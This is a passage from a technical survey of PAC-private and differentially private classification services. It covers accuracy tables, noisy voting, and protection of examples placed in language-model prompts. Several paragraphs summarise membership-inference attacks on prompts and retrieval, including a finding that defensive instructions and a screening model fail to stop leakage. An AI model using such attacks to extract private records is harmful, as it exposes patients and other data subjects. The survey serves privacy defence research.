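At larger budgets, scores could give slightly higher accuracy than hard labels because they carry more information and need little noise. On CIFAR-10 at b = 2⁻⁸, scores gave 93.8% accuracy and hard labels gave 93.5%. But that budget no longer limits membership guesses after a few hundred queries.

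### What the service costs to run

Most of the computation goes into training. The hospital trains 128 models, each on half the pool, so it processes as many records as it would in training 64 models on the whole pool. In a noisy vote, the teachers together process each record only once. The extra computation is trivial for logistic regression on six patient characteristics, because 128 such models have only 896 parameters in total. It is much larger for the 128 image networks in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which have 4.7 billion.

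The hospital trains these models before the service opens. With enough hardware, all 128 can then process a query at the same time, so the doctor waits about as long as for one model, although the total computation is still about 128 times as high. Calculating the noise and updating the belief add operations proportional to 128 × d² for d classes, or about 13,000 for ten classes and 1.3 million for 100. This is little compared with running the networks.

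The hospital could use fewer subsets so that it had fewer models to train. Any even number would still give each patient a 50% chance of being in the training set, and with fewer models to disagree, more answers would be unanimous. But with ten subsets, an attacker who knew the subsets would have a one in ten chance of guessing the entire training set before asking any questions. Zhu and colleagues note that a realistic attacker wouldn't know how the hospital had drawn the subsets, which might justify a smaller number, but they kept 128 to be cautious.

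Database queries allow a much larger saving. An earlier PAC-private database ran each query on 128 random halves of the data. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced these runs with a single pass that keeps 64 running totals. It turns each customer's ID into a scrambled 64-bit number, and each bit determines whether that customer counts toward one of the totals. Most queries then took about twice as long as they would without privacy. The single pass works because a count or a sum can be updated one record at a time. Training a neural network or a boosted-tree model can't be reduced to running totals, so a classification service still has to train each model separately.

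## How accurate are private answers on tables, images and text?

Private answers can be almost as accurate as ordinary ones or much worse, depending mainly on how often models trained on different records agree. Zhu and colleagues ran the broadest test, using the same PAC-private mechanism on two tables, two image collections and two text collections.

### Six datasets and three kinds of model

| Dataset | Question | Training records | Test records | Classes | Model |
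|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | Does this person earn over $50,000? | 39,073 | 9,769 | 2 | XGBoost |
| Bank Marketing | Will this client open a term deposit? | 32,950 | 8,238 | 2 | XGBoost |
| CIFAR-10 | What is in this photograph? | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same, with finer categories | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
| IMDb Reviews | Is this film review positive? | 25,000 | 25,000 | 2 | BERT-Small |
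| AG News | Which of four topics is this article about? | 120,000 | 7,600 | 4 | BERT-Small |

The researchers trained every model from scratch, so the image and text networks started with random parameters and learned only from the records in their own subset. All 128 subsets came from the training records. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers submitted every test record once, in random order, and then averaged the results across trials. Every trial used the same 128 models, so averaging reduced the effect of the random noise but not the effect of chance in the single round of training.

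The two baselines without privacy noise are a single model trained on the whole pool and the private service with its noise switched off. All figures are percentages of test records classified correctly.

| Dataset | Whole pool | Secret subset, no noise | b = 2⁻⁸ | b = 2⁻¹⁶ | b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 87.39 | 87.17 | 86.68 | 85.86 | 85.84 |
| Bank Marketing | 91.98 | 91.69 | 91.02 | 90.28 | 90.29 |
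| CIFAR-10 | 97.37 | 95.80 | 93.52 | 87.90 | 87.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.02 | 77.79 | 75.56 | 56.34 | 56.11 |
| IMDb Reviews | 87.10 | 85.13 | 84.46 | 69.32 | 69.10 |
| AG News | 91.61 | 90.44 | 87.95 | 79.42 | 79.25 |

Accuracy looks good at 2⁻⁸, but by the end of a trial no useful privacy guarantee remained on any of the six datasets. Accuracy is almost the same at 2⁻¹⁶ and 2⁻³², so a hospital that accepts the loss of accuracy at 2⁻¹⁶ might as well take the much stronger privacy guarantee at 2⁻³².

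### The cost of less data and the cost of noise

The service loses accuracy both because each model trains on only half the pool and because of the noise. The table lists each loss in percentage points at 2⁻³², and the possible share of contested queries (those on which at least one of the 128 models disagreed with the rest).

| Dataset | Lost by halving the data | Lost to noise | Contested queries |
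|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 0.22 | 1.33 | 3–28% |
| Bank Marketing | 0.29 | 1.40 | 3–19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.57 | 8.01 | 8–24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.23 | 21.68 | 22–88% |
| IMDb Reviews | 1.97 | 16.03 | 32–62% |
| AG News | 1.17 | 11.19 | 11–42% |

The ranges for contested queries are calculated from the accuracy figures. At this budget, answers to contested yes-or-no queries are random and right about half the time, so the contested share is at least twice the loss in accuracy. With more than two classes, the loss per contested query can be larger, so the contested share is only certain to be at least as large as the loss.

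The share of correct answers sets the upper limit on how many queries were contested. The service can be right on every unanimous query, but on at most half of the contested ones. This also holds with many classes, because very strong noise is as likely to put a class last as first, so no class can come first more than half the time. If 69.10% of the film reviews got the right answer, at most 62% can have been contested.

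Noise accounts for 78% to 91% of the total loss on every dataset. Larger subsets would therefore help mainly by making the models agree more often, and only a little by making each model more accurate.

The film-review models disagreed on at least 32% of reviews, more than the highest possible figure for either table or for CIFAR-10. AG News can't be ranked this way because its range of possible disagreement rates overlaps with most of the others.

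### Comparing with a guess

The raw accuracy figures make tables look easy to protect, partly because one answer is much more common than the other. In the public census data, about 76% of people earned $50,000 or less, and about 89% of the bank's clients did not open a deposit. A program that ignored its input and always gave the more common answer would reach those accuracies with perfect privacy.

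The next table shows the accuracy of the ordinary model and of the private service at 2⁻³², minus the accuracy of a program that always gives the same answer. The image and text test sets have the same number of examples in every class, so such a program scores 50% with two classes and 1% with a hundred.

| Dataset | Always the same answer | Ordinary model's gain | Private service's gain | Share of gain kept |
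|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 87.4 points | 77.8 points | 89% |
| Census Income | 76.1% | 11.3 points | 9.8 points | 86% |
| AG News | 25% | 66.6 points | 54.3 points | 81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 83.0 points | 55.1 points | 66% |
| IMDb Reviews | 50% | 37.1 points | 19.1 points | 51% |
| Bank Marketing | 88.7% | 3.2 points | 1.6 points | 48% |

Bank Marketing has the second-smallest loss but ranks last by the share of learning kept. Privacy removed roughly half of what the model had learned. The share kept could be anywhere from about 40% to 55%, because the random test split may contain slightly more or fewer customers who took a deposit than the full dataset, and a difference of a few tenths of a point is enough to move the estimate within that range.

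A hospital predicting a rare outcome would face the same problem. If one patient in ten responds to a drug, a service that never predicts a response is 90% accurate but useless. The models are also more likely to disagree about possible responders than about patients who clearly won't respond, so the coin tosses may decide the answers for the patients who matter most. The hospital should check how many true responders the service still identifies when its answers are private.

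CIFAR-10 comes out best on this measure, but a user might notice the added errors more there than on the census data. The ordinary model gets about one photograph in 38 wrong, while the private service gets one in eight wrong. On the census data, the error rate rises from one in eight to one in seven.

### What makes the models disagree?

Data type alone is a poor explanation, since noise reduced accuracy far more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 with the same network. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and therefore a tenth as many photographs of each, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

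The number of classes isn't decisive either, nor is the number of training records per class. AG News has twice as many classes as the film reviews but lost 5 fewer points of accuracy to noise. CIFAR-10 lost less than either text task, although it has only 5,000 training photographs per class, compared with 30,000 articles per class for AG News and 12,500 reviews per class for the film reviews.

Extra classes reduce accuracy less than they might, because the noise can only produce a class that some model predicted. Similarly, noisy confidence scores at 2⁻³² still gave 31.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 1% expected from random guessing, probably because the models' scores varied among only a few plausible classes for each picture. On Bank Marketing, the noisy scores were almost 39 points less accurate than always answering "no". Hard labels were between 19 and 54 points more accurate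 than scores across the six datasets, so the choice of output can matter more than the type of data.

Zhu and colleagues suggest predicting how much accuracy will be lost to noise from how much a model loses when it trains on half the records. If halving the data barely lowers accuracy, the models probably have enough examples to learn similar rules. The six results mostly fit, since ranking the datasets by either loss gives the same order except that CIFAR-10 and AG News swap places. The hospital could therefore train two models, one on all its records and one on half, to get an early warning of a large loss to noise before it trains 128.

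The predictor predicts the order of the losses better than their size. The noise reduced accuracy by 3.5 to 6 times as much as halving the data did on the tables and images, and by 8 to 10 times as much on the text tasks. Two models can have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes, and this apparently happened more with the text networks than with the others.

Zhu and colleagues used XGBoost only on tables, Wide-ResNet only on images and BERT-Small only on text, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the text models were unstable because of the text or because of the network. XGBoost's many small trees tend to average out chance variations in the training data. Training a small network on the census table, or a linear classifier on word counts from the film reviews, would help separate the two explanations.

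Zhang and Vorobeychik also tested one set of PAC mechanisms on both images and text, adding noise to the raw scores of classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and AG News. With a budget of half a nat, their method, which learns the shape of the noise, reached 87.0% accuracy on AG News, compared with 97.1% without noise. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 30.9%, compared with 71.8% without noise. The method did much better on text than on photographs, the reverse of Zhu and colleagues' result. However, the two studies are not closely comparable, because the secret in Zhang and Vorobeychik's experiments appears to be the image or article given to the classifier, not the records used to train it.

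Accuracy also depends on where the queries come from. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues took the service they had trained on CIFAR-10 and queried it with 210,000 photographs of the same ten kinds of object from ImageNet, a large public image collection. At a budget of 2⁻³², accuracy was 58.66%, compared with 87.79% on CIFAR-10's own test images. A statistical filter, which keeps almost only unanimous answers at such a small budget, accepted 40% of the labels, and more than 95% of those were correct. Roughly 60% of the ImageNet photographs therefore did not get unanimous answers, compared with at most 24% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

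This is a risk for a service open to outside doctors, whose patients may be older, come from different backgrounds or have been measured on different machines. An ordinary model would make more mistakes on these patients. A private service would also give more random answers, so a test on the hospital's own patients would overstate its accuracy on outside patients.

Both tables had more than 30,000 training records, far more than the 964 patients in the LORIS cohort. *Private Linear Regression with Differential Privacy and PAC Privacy* (Yang, 2024) provides some evidence from smaller tables, though for a different task. It fitted linear regressions to three tables with 24, 103 and 201 records and released the weights. PAC privacy gave better predictions than DP-SGD at equal limits on membership guesses, especially under strict guarantees. It needed a penalty on large weights to work reliably,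 because a regression without one can change a lot when a few records change. The same precaution would make sense for a hospital with few patients, because it would make the 128 models more similar.

### Would pretrained models agree more often?

Zhu and colleagues' text networks learned English and the task at the same time. Most developers would instead start with a model pretrained on a large public text collection, then adjust it on their own records. If all 128 models started from the same pretrained parameters, they would have much more in common before training on any private data.

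A direct test would repeat the film-review experiment with a pretrained BERT, but the nearest evidence comes from text generation. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) kept the parameters of GPT-2-small, a public language model, fixed and trained 128 adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. Each adapter was trained on one of many overlapping subsets of a collection of Wikipedia articles that stood in for private text.

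For each token (a word or part of a word), the public model lists candidates without using the private text, and each adapted model votes for one. The service protects the secret model's vote the same way it protects a class label. The winning token is added to the text, which becomes the input for choosing the next token.

With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per token, the service kept 74% of the improvement from adapting the model. Accuracy was about the same at every budget from 2⁻⁴ down to 2⁻³². Where the models disagreed, the noise changed 26% of tokens at the largest budget and 52% at the smallest. But the models agreed on most tokens, and the additional changes barely reduced accuracy.

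That last point may not carry over to classification. A sentence can often continue in several reasonable ways, so when the models disagree about the next word, the secret model's choice may be little better than the alternative. In the film-review test, the noise lowered accuracy by 16 points, which could only happen if the models were right much more often than chance on the reviews that divided them. The high rate of agreement is more encouraging, although the public model's candidate list may explain some of it.

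Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZero*, used much larger pretrained models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and protected the training updates instead of the answers. At each step they tried a small random change to the parameters, then used each of 128 candidate subsets to choose between that direction and the opposite one. On many steps every subset gave the same direction, which the researchers could release without noise.

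In the strictest version, they always followed the majority of the subsets. This reveals nothing about which subset is secret because the majority is the same in every case, although the majority still depends on the pool as a whole. In all 16 settings, the resulting models were within 2 points of models trained the same way without privacy. One of the two tasks was judging the sentiment of short film reviews, which is similar to the task on which the untrained BERT-Small networks had lost 16 points to noise.

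The comparison supports pretraining only indirectly, because agreeing on one of two directions for a tiny change is different from agreeing on a particular review's label, and the non-private version used the same coarse training method. Pretraining also helps privacy only if the public data doesn't already contain the private records. Pretraining is a newer option for tables. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) builds privacy into a model pretrained on simulated tables, and *TabPATE* (2026) tests private methods on five real tables with 748 to 5,404 records.

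### PAC privacy and noisy voting at equal limits

Noisy voting works with any model, so it is a natural method to compare with PAC privacy. Zhu and colleagues compared the two for different numbers of queries, with the same limit on the success of membership guesses. For noisy voting, they split each pool into K separate parts, where K was 25, 50, 100, 200, 250 or 500, and trained a teacher on each part with the same model and training procedure as for PAC privacy. The teachers voted with hard labels, and the researchers used the exact composition formula to set the amount of Gaussian noise.

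They then reported the best K after seeing the results and did not count that choice against the privacy budget. This favours voting, because a real hospital would have to pick K in advance or use some of its privacy budget to find it. They also left out data-dependent accounting, which would have favoured voting too, because a PAC guarantee is fixed before the service opens and they wanted voting's guarantee to be fixed in advance as well.

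The noise in voting grows with √T even when all the teachers agree, so accuracy eventually falls to chance. The table gives the accuracy of a vote at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in the best case, where all 500 teachers vote for the right answer.

| Queries (T) | σ, in votes | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 98% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 528 | 75% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 1,669 | 58% | 15% |
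| 1,000,000 | 5,277 | 53% | 12% |

PAC privacy gives the same 73.1% limit on the success rate of membership guesses with a total budget of about 0.11 nats. That is about 2⁻¹⁶ nats per query for 10,000 queries and about 2⁻²³ for a million. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 88% in both cases.

Real teachers do worse than the table suggests because they rarely all agree, and the amount of data each one sees explains why.

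| Dataset | Records per PAC model | Per teacher, K = 25 | Per teacher, K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 19,537 | 1,563 | 78 |
| Bank Marketing | 16,475 | 1,318 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| IMDb Reviews | 12,500 | 1,000 | 50 |
| AG News | 60,000 | 4,800 | 240 |

On CIFAR-100, no choice of K, the number of teachers, gives each teacher enough photographs and also gives the vote a large enough lead over the noise. With 500 teachers, each trains on an average of one photograph per class. With 25 teachers, each trains on 20 per class, but even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 25. After 100 queries at ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is already twice that lead, and a unanimous vote between two classes gives the right answer only 63% of the time.

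Voting should work best where a weak teacher is almost as good as a strong one and the service answers few queries. The census data are the most likely example. The student that Papernot and colleagues trained on about 500 private census labels came within about 2 points of the PAC-private service's accuracy. The two experiments used different models and guarantees, so the comparison is rough.

Even if data-dependent accounting cut the privacy loss a hundredfold, a million queries would only get the results that 10,000 get now. With ten classes, the answer would still be wrong about two times in three, even when the vote was unanimous.

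The two guarantees differ even when they limit membership guesses equally, because PAC privacy's limit depends on the secret choice of subset. Part of PAC privacy's advantage therefore comes from its narrower guarantee, and the comparison can't measure that part.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found a similar gap in text generation. They compared their service with PMixED, a differentially private method that pulls the predictions of several privately adapted models toward those of a public model and then averages them. At equal limits on membership guesses, their service kept 98% of the gain it had without privacy, whether it generated 100 tokens or a million. PMixED never kept more than 56% of its gain, and by a million tokens it kept between 1% and 3%. Unlike a noisy vote, which falls back on random answers, PMixED falls back on the public model, so its text would remain readable but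 reflect almost nothing of the private data.

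## How can examples placed in a model's prompt be protected?

A hospital can also build a classifier without training a model. It gives a pretrained model some labelled records and a new record without a label, then asks the model to fill in the missing label. This is called in-context learning. The whole input is the prompt, and the labelled records in it are the context. The model's parameters don't change, so the private records affect its answers only through the context.

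Examples placed in a prompt can still leak through the model's answers. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, put one labelled text at a time in the prompt of GPT-3 Babbage, an OpenAI language model. They then measured the probability the model gave to the correct label of that text and of 50 others. Over 100 prompts, the text in the prompt scored higher than another text chosen at random 84% of the time on average.

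Telling the model to keep its examples secret does not reliably protect them. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a random string of characters in one example in half of their runs, then asked questions designed to make the model's label depend on that string. They could tell whether the string was there even when the prompt contained defensive instructions or a second model, GPT-5, screened the answers for leaks.

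DP-SGD protects data during training, so it can't be applied directly to examples that are simply placed in a prompt. Duan and colleagues instead used it to train a soft prompt, a short series of numbers that goes in front of the input. This method classified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.3% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 95.6% without privacy. But training a soft prompt requires gradients from inside the model, which commercial services usually don't provide.

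A noisy vote needs only the model's answers. The hospital divides its examples among many prompts, and each prompt turns the same frozen model into a different teacher. Creating a teacher takes no computation, and one example can be enough because the model has already learned the language. In-context learning therefore greatly reduces the drawbacks of splitting the data. However, the privacy guarantee covers only the answers, so an outside company that runs the model would see every example.

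### Attacks on tables in a prompt

TabPFN is a model pretrained on simulated tables that takes a labelled table as its context. *TabPATE* reports the results of four membership attacks on it, averaged over five datasets. The figures are the percentage of members that each attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

| What the attacker sees | Attacker can only ask questions | Attacker can also add examples |
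|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.4% | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | 9.9% | 75.4% |

An attacker who sees only labels and can't change the context can make small random changes to a record and count how often the label stays the same. The attacker learns very little this way, because the attack does little better than random guessing, which would catch 1%. The attack on probabilities is LiRA, adapted to compare contexts with and without the target record.

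An attacker who can add examples to the prompt inserts copies of the target record with the wrong label. If the real record is already in the prompt, its correct label counteracts the false ones, so it takes more copies to change the model's answer. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can add 20 false copies and measure how far its confidence falls.

A hospital that chooses its own examples faces only the attacks in the middle column. The 9.9% figure is also uncertain, because another table in the same work gives an average of 17.3% for the same attack. The higher average is mainly due to one dataset, on which the attack identified 64.3% of members.

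### Replacing the private table with made-up records

The TabPATE method uses the teachers to label invented records, which then replace the private ones:

1. Split the private table into parts that do not overlap, and give each part to the same frozen model as its context.
2. Make up unlabelled records by drawing each feature at random from its known range.
3. Have every teacher label each made-up record, and pass the votes through the confident aggregator, which returns a noisy label only if enough teachers agree.
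4. Stop when the privacy budget runs out, and release the labelled records as a new context.

The private data affect the result only through the noisy votes. By post-processing, the hospital can therefore use the new context to answer any number of queries, or publish it. The ranges must come from general knowledge, such as plausible human ages, because the highest and lowest values in the hospital's own table would reveal something about individual patients.

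The researchers tested the method on five tables with two classes each. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Neural network trained with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Context of noisy averages (DP-TabICL) | 51.9% | 52.3% |
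| Context of private synthetic data | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Noisy vote on each query | 52.6% | 61.3% |
| PromptPATE | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| TabPATE | 55.6% | 71.2% |

PromptPATE, which Duan and colleagues designed for text, has the teachers label real public inputs instead of made-up ones. In this test it used 30% of the training data as its public records, an advantage a hospital may not have. Taking a noisy vote on each query does worse than either method because every answer uses up some of the privacy budget.

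These averages may be unreliable. Three very different methods have identical scores, which is suspicious, and TabPATE's results on the individual datasets don't average to the figures above. With records drawn from feature ranges, they average 62.0% at ε = 1 and 64.5% at ε = 10. PromptPATE's results average 61.2% and 68.0%, close to its figures in the table. It is therefore unclear whether TabPATE or PromptPATE is more accurate at either setting.

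The stronger results also come with a weak guarantee, since ε = 10 allows an attacker to guess membership correctly more than 99.99% of the time. In practice, LiRA did little better than chance against the new context on one dataset, German Credit, at both values of ε.

German Credit has 1,000 records, about as many as the LORIS cohort. Its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% without privacy to 54.3% at ε = 1 and 56.5% at ε = 10. On a diabetes table with 768 records, balanced accuracy was slightly higher with privacy than without, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The method can therefore work on small tables, but the hospital can't assume it will.

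### Where feature ranges are not enough

Random records are useful for tables because a table has a limited number of columns, each with a known type and range. Enough random records fall near real cases for the teachers' labels to show the boundary between the classes. Random pixels almost never form a photograph, and random words almost never form a sentence, so labeling them would teach the model little about real images or text. PromptPATE therefore needs public inputs.

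The method can also fail on tabular data when one class is rare. On Wilt, a highly imbalanced dataset about diseased trees, records drawn evenly from the feature ranges gave 62% balanced accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 89% without privacy. Balanced accuracy rose to 88% when the researchers used part of the privacy budget to make noisy estimates of each feature's average and spread, and drew the records from those estimates.

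But the same change lowered balanced accuracy on the diabetes table from 75.7% to 63.8%, and on German Credit from 56.5% to 50.0%, which is the score for always giving the same answer. The hospital would have to choose between the two versions in advance or use some of its privacy budget to find out which works better.

Numerical predictions are harder still. The mechanism averages the teachers' predictions and adds noise to the average. Errors are scaled so that always predicting the mean gives about 1. At ε = 10, the average error over eight datasets was 0.81 with feature ranges and 0.76 with the noisy estimates, compared with 0.61 for PromptPATE and 0.41 without privacy. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the error rose from 0.24 without privacy to 0.95, so the private context was barely better than predicting the mean price for every house.

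### Labelling public text

For text, Duan and colleagues gave 200 teachers one private example each and had them vote on labels for up to 500 public texts. They tried the labelled texts as prompts and chose the one that was most accurate on other texts the teachers had labelled, so the choice used no more of the privacy budget. That single labelled public text then served as the prompt for all later queries.

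The table shows accuracy with GPT-3 Babbage at δ = 10⁻⁶. The last column shows the accuracy with the best of 200 private examples, used without protection.

| Task | Classes | No examples | PromptPATE | ε | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 2 | 76.3% | 88.8% | 0.178 | 93.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 62.0% | 71.7% | 0.248 | 78.2% |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 40.7% | 52.8% | 0.281 | 58.7% |
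| DBpedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 14 | 44.2% | 80.3% | 0.194 | 85.6% |

An ε below 0.3 limits the accuracy of membership guesses to about 57%, a far stronger guarantee than in the original PATE experiments. The privacy loss was low partly because a prompt needs few labels, and accuracy stopped improving after about 100 queries. It also helped that the teachers often agreed, probably because they all used the same language model. But these ε values depend on the votes, so the hospital couldn't promise them in advance.

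The public texts above came from the same source as the private ones. When they came from a different source, accuracy fell by about two points on SST-2 and TREC, four on AG News and six on DBpedia. A hospital could therefore use public text that only loosely resembles its own records, though it would lose some accuracy.

*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for public inputs by having a language model write synthetic examples under differential privacy. The hospital can also reuse these examples freely, but generating them takes more computation and requires access to the model's scores for each possible next token.

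### Voting on each query

Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, keep the private examples and protect each answer. For every query, they draw about 40 of 8,000 examples at random, divide them among ten prompts and release the winner of a Gaussian vote. They set the noise for a total of 10,000 queries. These are the results with GPT-3 Babbage:

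| Task | No examples | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Vote without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| AG News | 52.6% | 75.5% | 81.0% | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| TREC | 23.0% | 24.5% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 26.3% |

The examples hardly helped on Amazon and TREC even without noise, so those results are of little use for judging how much privacy protection reduces the examples' benefit. On AG News, which is more informative, the vote kept 77% of that benefit at ε = 1 and 96% at ε = 3.

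Answering 10,000 queries at ε = 1 would normally require noise of about 528 votes, far too much for a vote among ten. But because the examples are selected at random, each has only a 0.5% chance of being used for a given query. Most answers therefore don't depend on it, and the attacker can't tell which ones do. This effect, called privacy amplification by subsampling, reduces the necessary noise to roughly three votes. With two classes, noise of that size reverses a unanimous vote of ten only about 1% of the time.

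The hospital needs a large collection for this to work. If it drew 40 of the 964 patients in the LORIS cohort for each query, each patient would have a 4% chance of being drawn, and the amplification would be much weaker.

### Using scores instead of votes

With only a handful of examples, a vote throws away too much information. Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Private PoEtry*, give each example its own prompt and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each class. They limit how far one example can change a score, then choose a class at random, strongly favouring high totals. Here is how this compared with a noisy vote at ε = 4, using the language model Qwen3-4B:

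| Task | No examples | Vote, 8 examples | Scores, 8 examples | Vote, 25 examples | Scores, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 65.4% | 65.5% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 87.0% |
| DBpedia | 71.2% | 46.3% | 87.3% | 85.7% | 88.0% |
| TREC | 68.4% | 52.4% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 78.8% |

With eight examples, the noisy vote was no better than leaving the examples out, and much worse on two of the tasks. The scores came within three points of those from an ordinary prompt with all eight examples. With 25 examples, the vote had almost caught up.

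Under PAC privacy, scores did much worse than hard labels. But a standard noisy vote adds noise even when the teachers agree, so switching to scores would not lose any exact unanimous answers.

The method needs the model's probabilities, which some services don't return. More importantly, ε = 4 is the privacy loss from a single answer, and it allows membership guesses to be right 98% of the time. These results therefore don't show that a service could answer thousands of queries, as Wu and colleagues aimed to do.

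The same approach works with images, though it needs more examples. Romijnders and colleagues showed a vision-language model pictures, each labelled with one of five invented names, so that the model could learn the names only from its prompt. At ε = 1, accuracy was 35% with four examples and 79% with 20. Without privacy, it was about 89% in both cases. Protecting images token by token scales poorly, because one picture can take up hundreds of tokens. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) instead adds noise to the model's internal signals, which requires access to them.

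### Retrieving relevant examples

Many services search for the stored examples most similar to each query instead of picking them at random, because irrelevant examples can make the answers worse than using none. Wu and colleagues' privacy accounting assumes random selection, so it doesn't hold for these services. An attacker who asks about a particular patient raises the chance that the patient's record is used from 0.5% under random selection to nearly 100%.

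*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) tests whether a service holds a document by sending only the document's opening words and a question about it. If the service holds the full document, the search may find it from those few words, and the model can then answer correctly. Otherwise the model often lacks the information it needs. Each query looks like an ordinary incomplete request, so the service would have trouble noticing the attack. Dividing the retrieved examples among several prompts and combining the answers substantially reduced the leak.

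*Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) restores a formal guarantee by giving each record its own privacy budget. A record uses some of its budget only when the search picks it, and the service stops using the record before its budget runs out. The guarantee also requires that changing one record changes the search results by at most one record. A search that compares the query with every stored record meets this condition, but faster approximate searches may not.

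In tests with 200 queries each on AG News and TREC, relevant examples gave better accuracy than random ones, even without the benefit of subsampling. But each record could be used only once, and every query used 40 records. At that rate, the 120,000 training articles in AG News would last for 3,000 queries, and the 964 LORIS patients would last for 24 queries. Records similar to common queries would run out first, so later users with similar questions would get less relevant examples. A larger privacy budget per record would allow reuse, but with either more noise in each answer or a weaker privacy guarantee.

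### From labels to generated text

A simple vote doesn't work for generated text because there are too many possible answers. Wu and colleagues point out that a 100-token reply, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible forms. Two teachers would almost never write the same one. Teachers do agree when they vote on each token separately, but then every token counts as a query, and a budget of 10,000 queries covers only 100 replies of that length.

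Their solution is to have each teacher write a full reply, privately select words that appear in many of the replies, and ask the model to write a new reply using those words. They tested this on summaries of chat conversations, scoring each summary from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with a human summary. The best version scored 40.0 at ε = 1, compared with 35.3 without examples and 43.3 with unprotected examples.

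Voting on each token becomes practical if most tokens need no noise. In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's PAC-private text service with 128 adapters, all the adapted models chose the same next token 83% of the time. On unseen articles, the public model predicted the next token correctly 38.2% of the time, compared with 43.9% for a model adapted on all the private articles. The private service reached 42.4% at b = 2⁻³² nats per token, keeping 74% of the gain from adaptation. Most of the loss came from training each adapter on only half the articles, and the noise accounted for about 0.4 points.

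At that budget, the 51.08% limit on membership guesses covers 10,000 replies of 100 tokens, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating memorised text. Generating each token took about five times as long with all 128 adapters as with a single model. The test used one small language model and one collection of articles, so the rate of agreement could be quite different for a hospital's notes. The privacy proof would also cover 128 prompts containing overlapping sets of examples. This would avoid training adapters, but accuracy would still depend on how often the prompts led to the same answer.

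## When is it better to release a private model?

A hospital that wants outside doctors to benefit from its classifier can keep the model hidden and give private answers until its privacy budget runs out. It can also use private answers to train a second model, called the student, and publish that. Or it can train a model privately from the start, usually with DP-SGD, which protects each training step. Doctors could query a student or a privately trained model without limit, because these queries are post-processing, which reveals nothing more about the training data.

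### The 2020 comparison

Van der Maaten and Hannun were the first to compare private answers and private training experimentally. Two of their five methods protect the answers: adding noise to a linear model's logits, and Dwork and Feldman's randomised vote. The other three, which protect the model, are DP-SGD, adding noise to the finished parameters, and loss perturbation, which adds a random term to the training loss so that the parameters that minimise it are also random.

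In experiments with linear models on MNIST digits (ε = 1, δ = 0, 100 repetitions), a vote among 256 teachers was the most accurate method for small numbers of queries, but loss perturbation overtook it at about 80. Voting becomes less accurate as the number of queries, T, grows because it picks each digit with probability proportional to exp(ε × votes / T). Even a unanimous vote for the right digit returns it only 73% of the time at 80 queries and 59% at 100. The accuracy of a privately trained model doesn't depend on T.

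Allowing δ = 10⁻⁵ removed the vote's advantage. Loss perturbation and DP-SGD (which can't run with δ = 0) then did at least as well as voting at every number of queries. A positive δ permits Gaussian noise, which is much smaller than the noise needed at δ = 0 when a model has many parameters. A linear model that classifies 784-pixel images into ten digits has 7,840 parameters. At ε = 1, the formulas for loss perturbation give a noise vector with an average length of about 22,000 when δ = 0 and about 1,260 when δ = 10⁻⁵. For a vote on 100 queries, the same change in δ only doubles the weight of each teacher's vote.

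On CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers compared DP-SGD with a vote among 16 teacher networks at δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 1, DP-SGD was more accurate from about five queries onward. The ratio of queries to teachers is the same as in the MNIST result (5/16 = 80/256), so the number of teachers probably explains much of the difference between the two crossing points. Both methods performed poorly even at ε = 5, where the better one was at least 30% less accurate than the 86.6% that the network reached without privacy.

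Voting did relatively well with small training sets, and private training did relatively well with large ones, where the same amount of noise matters less. Van der Maaten and Hannun concluded that private training was often the better choice even for an owner who only wants to release answers.

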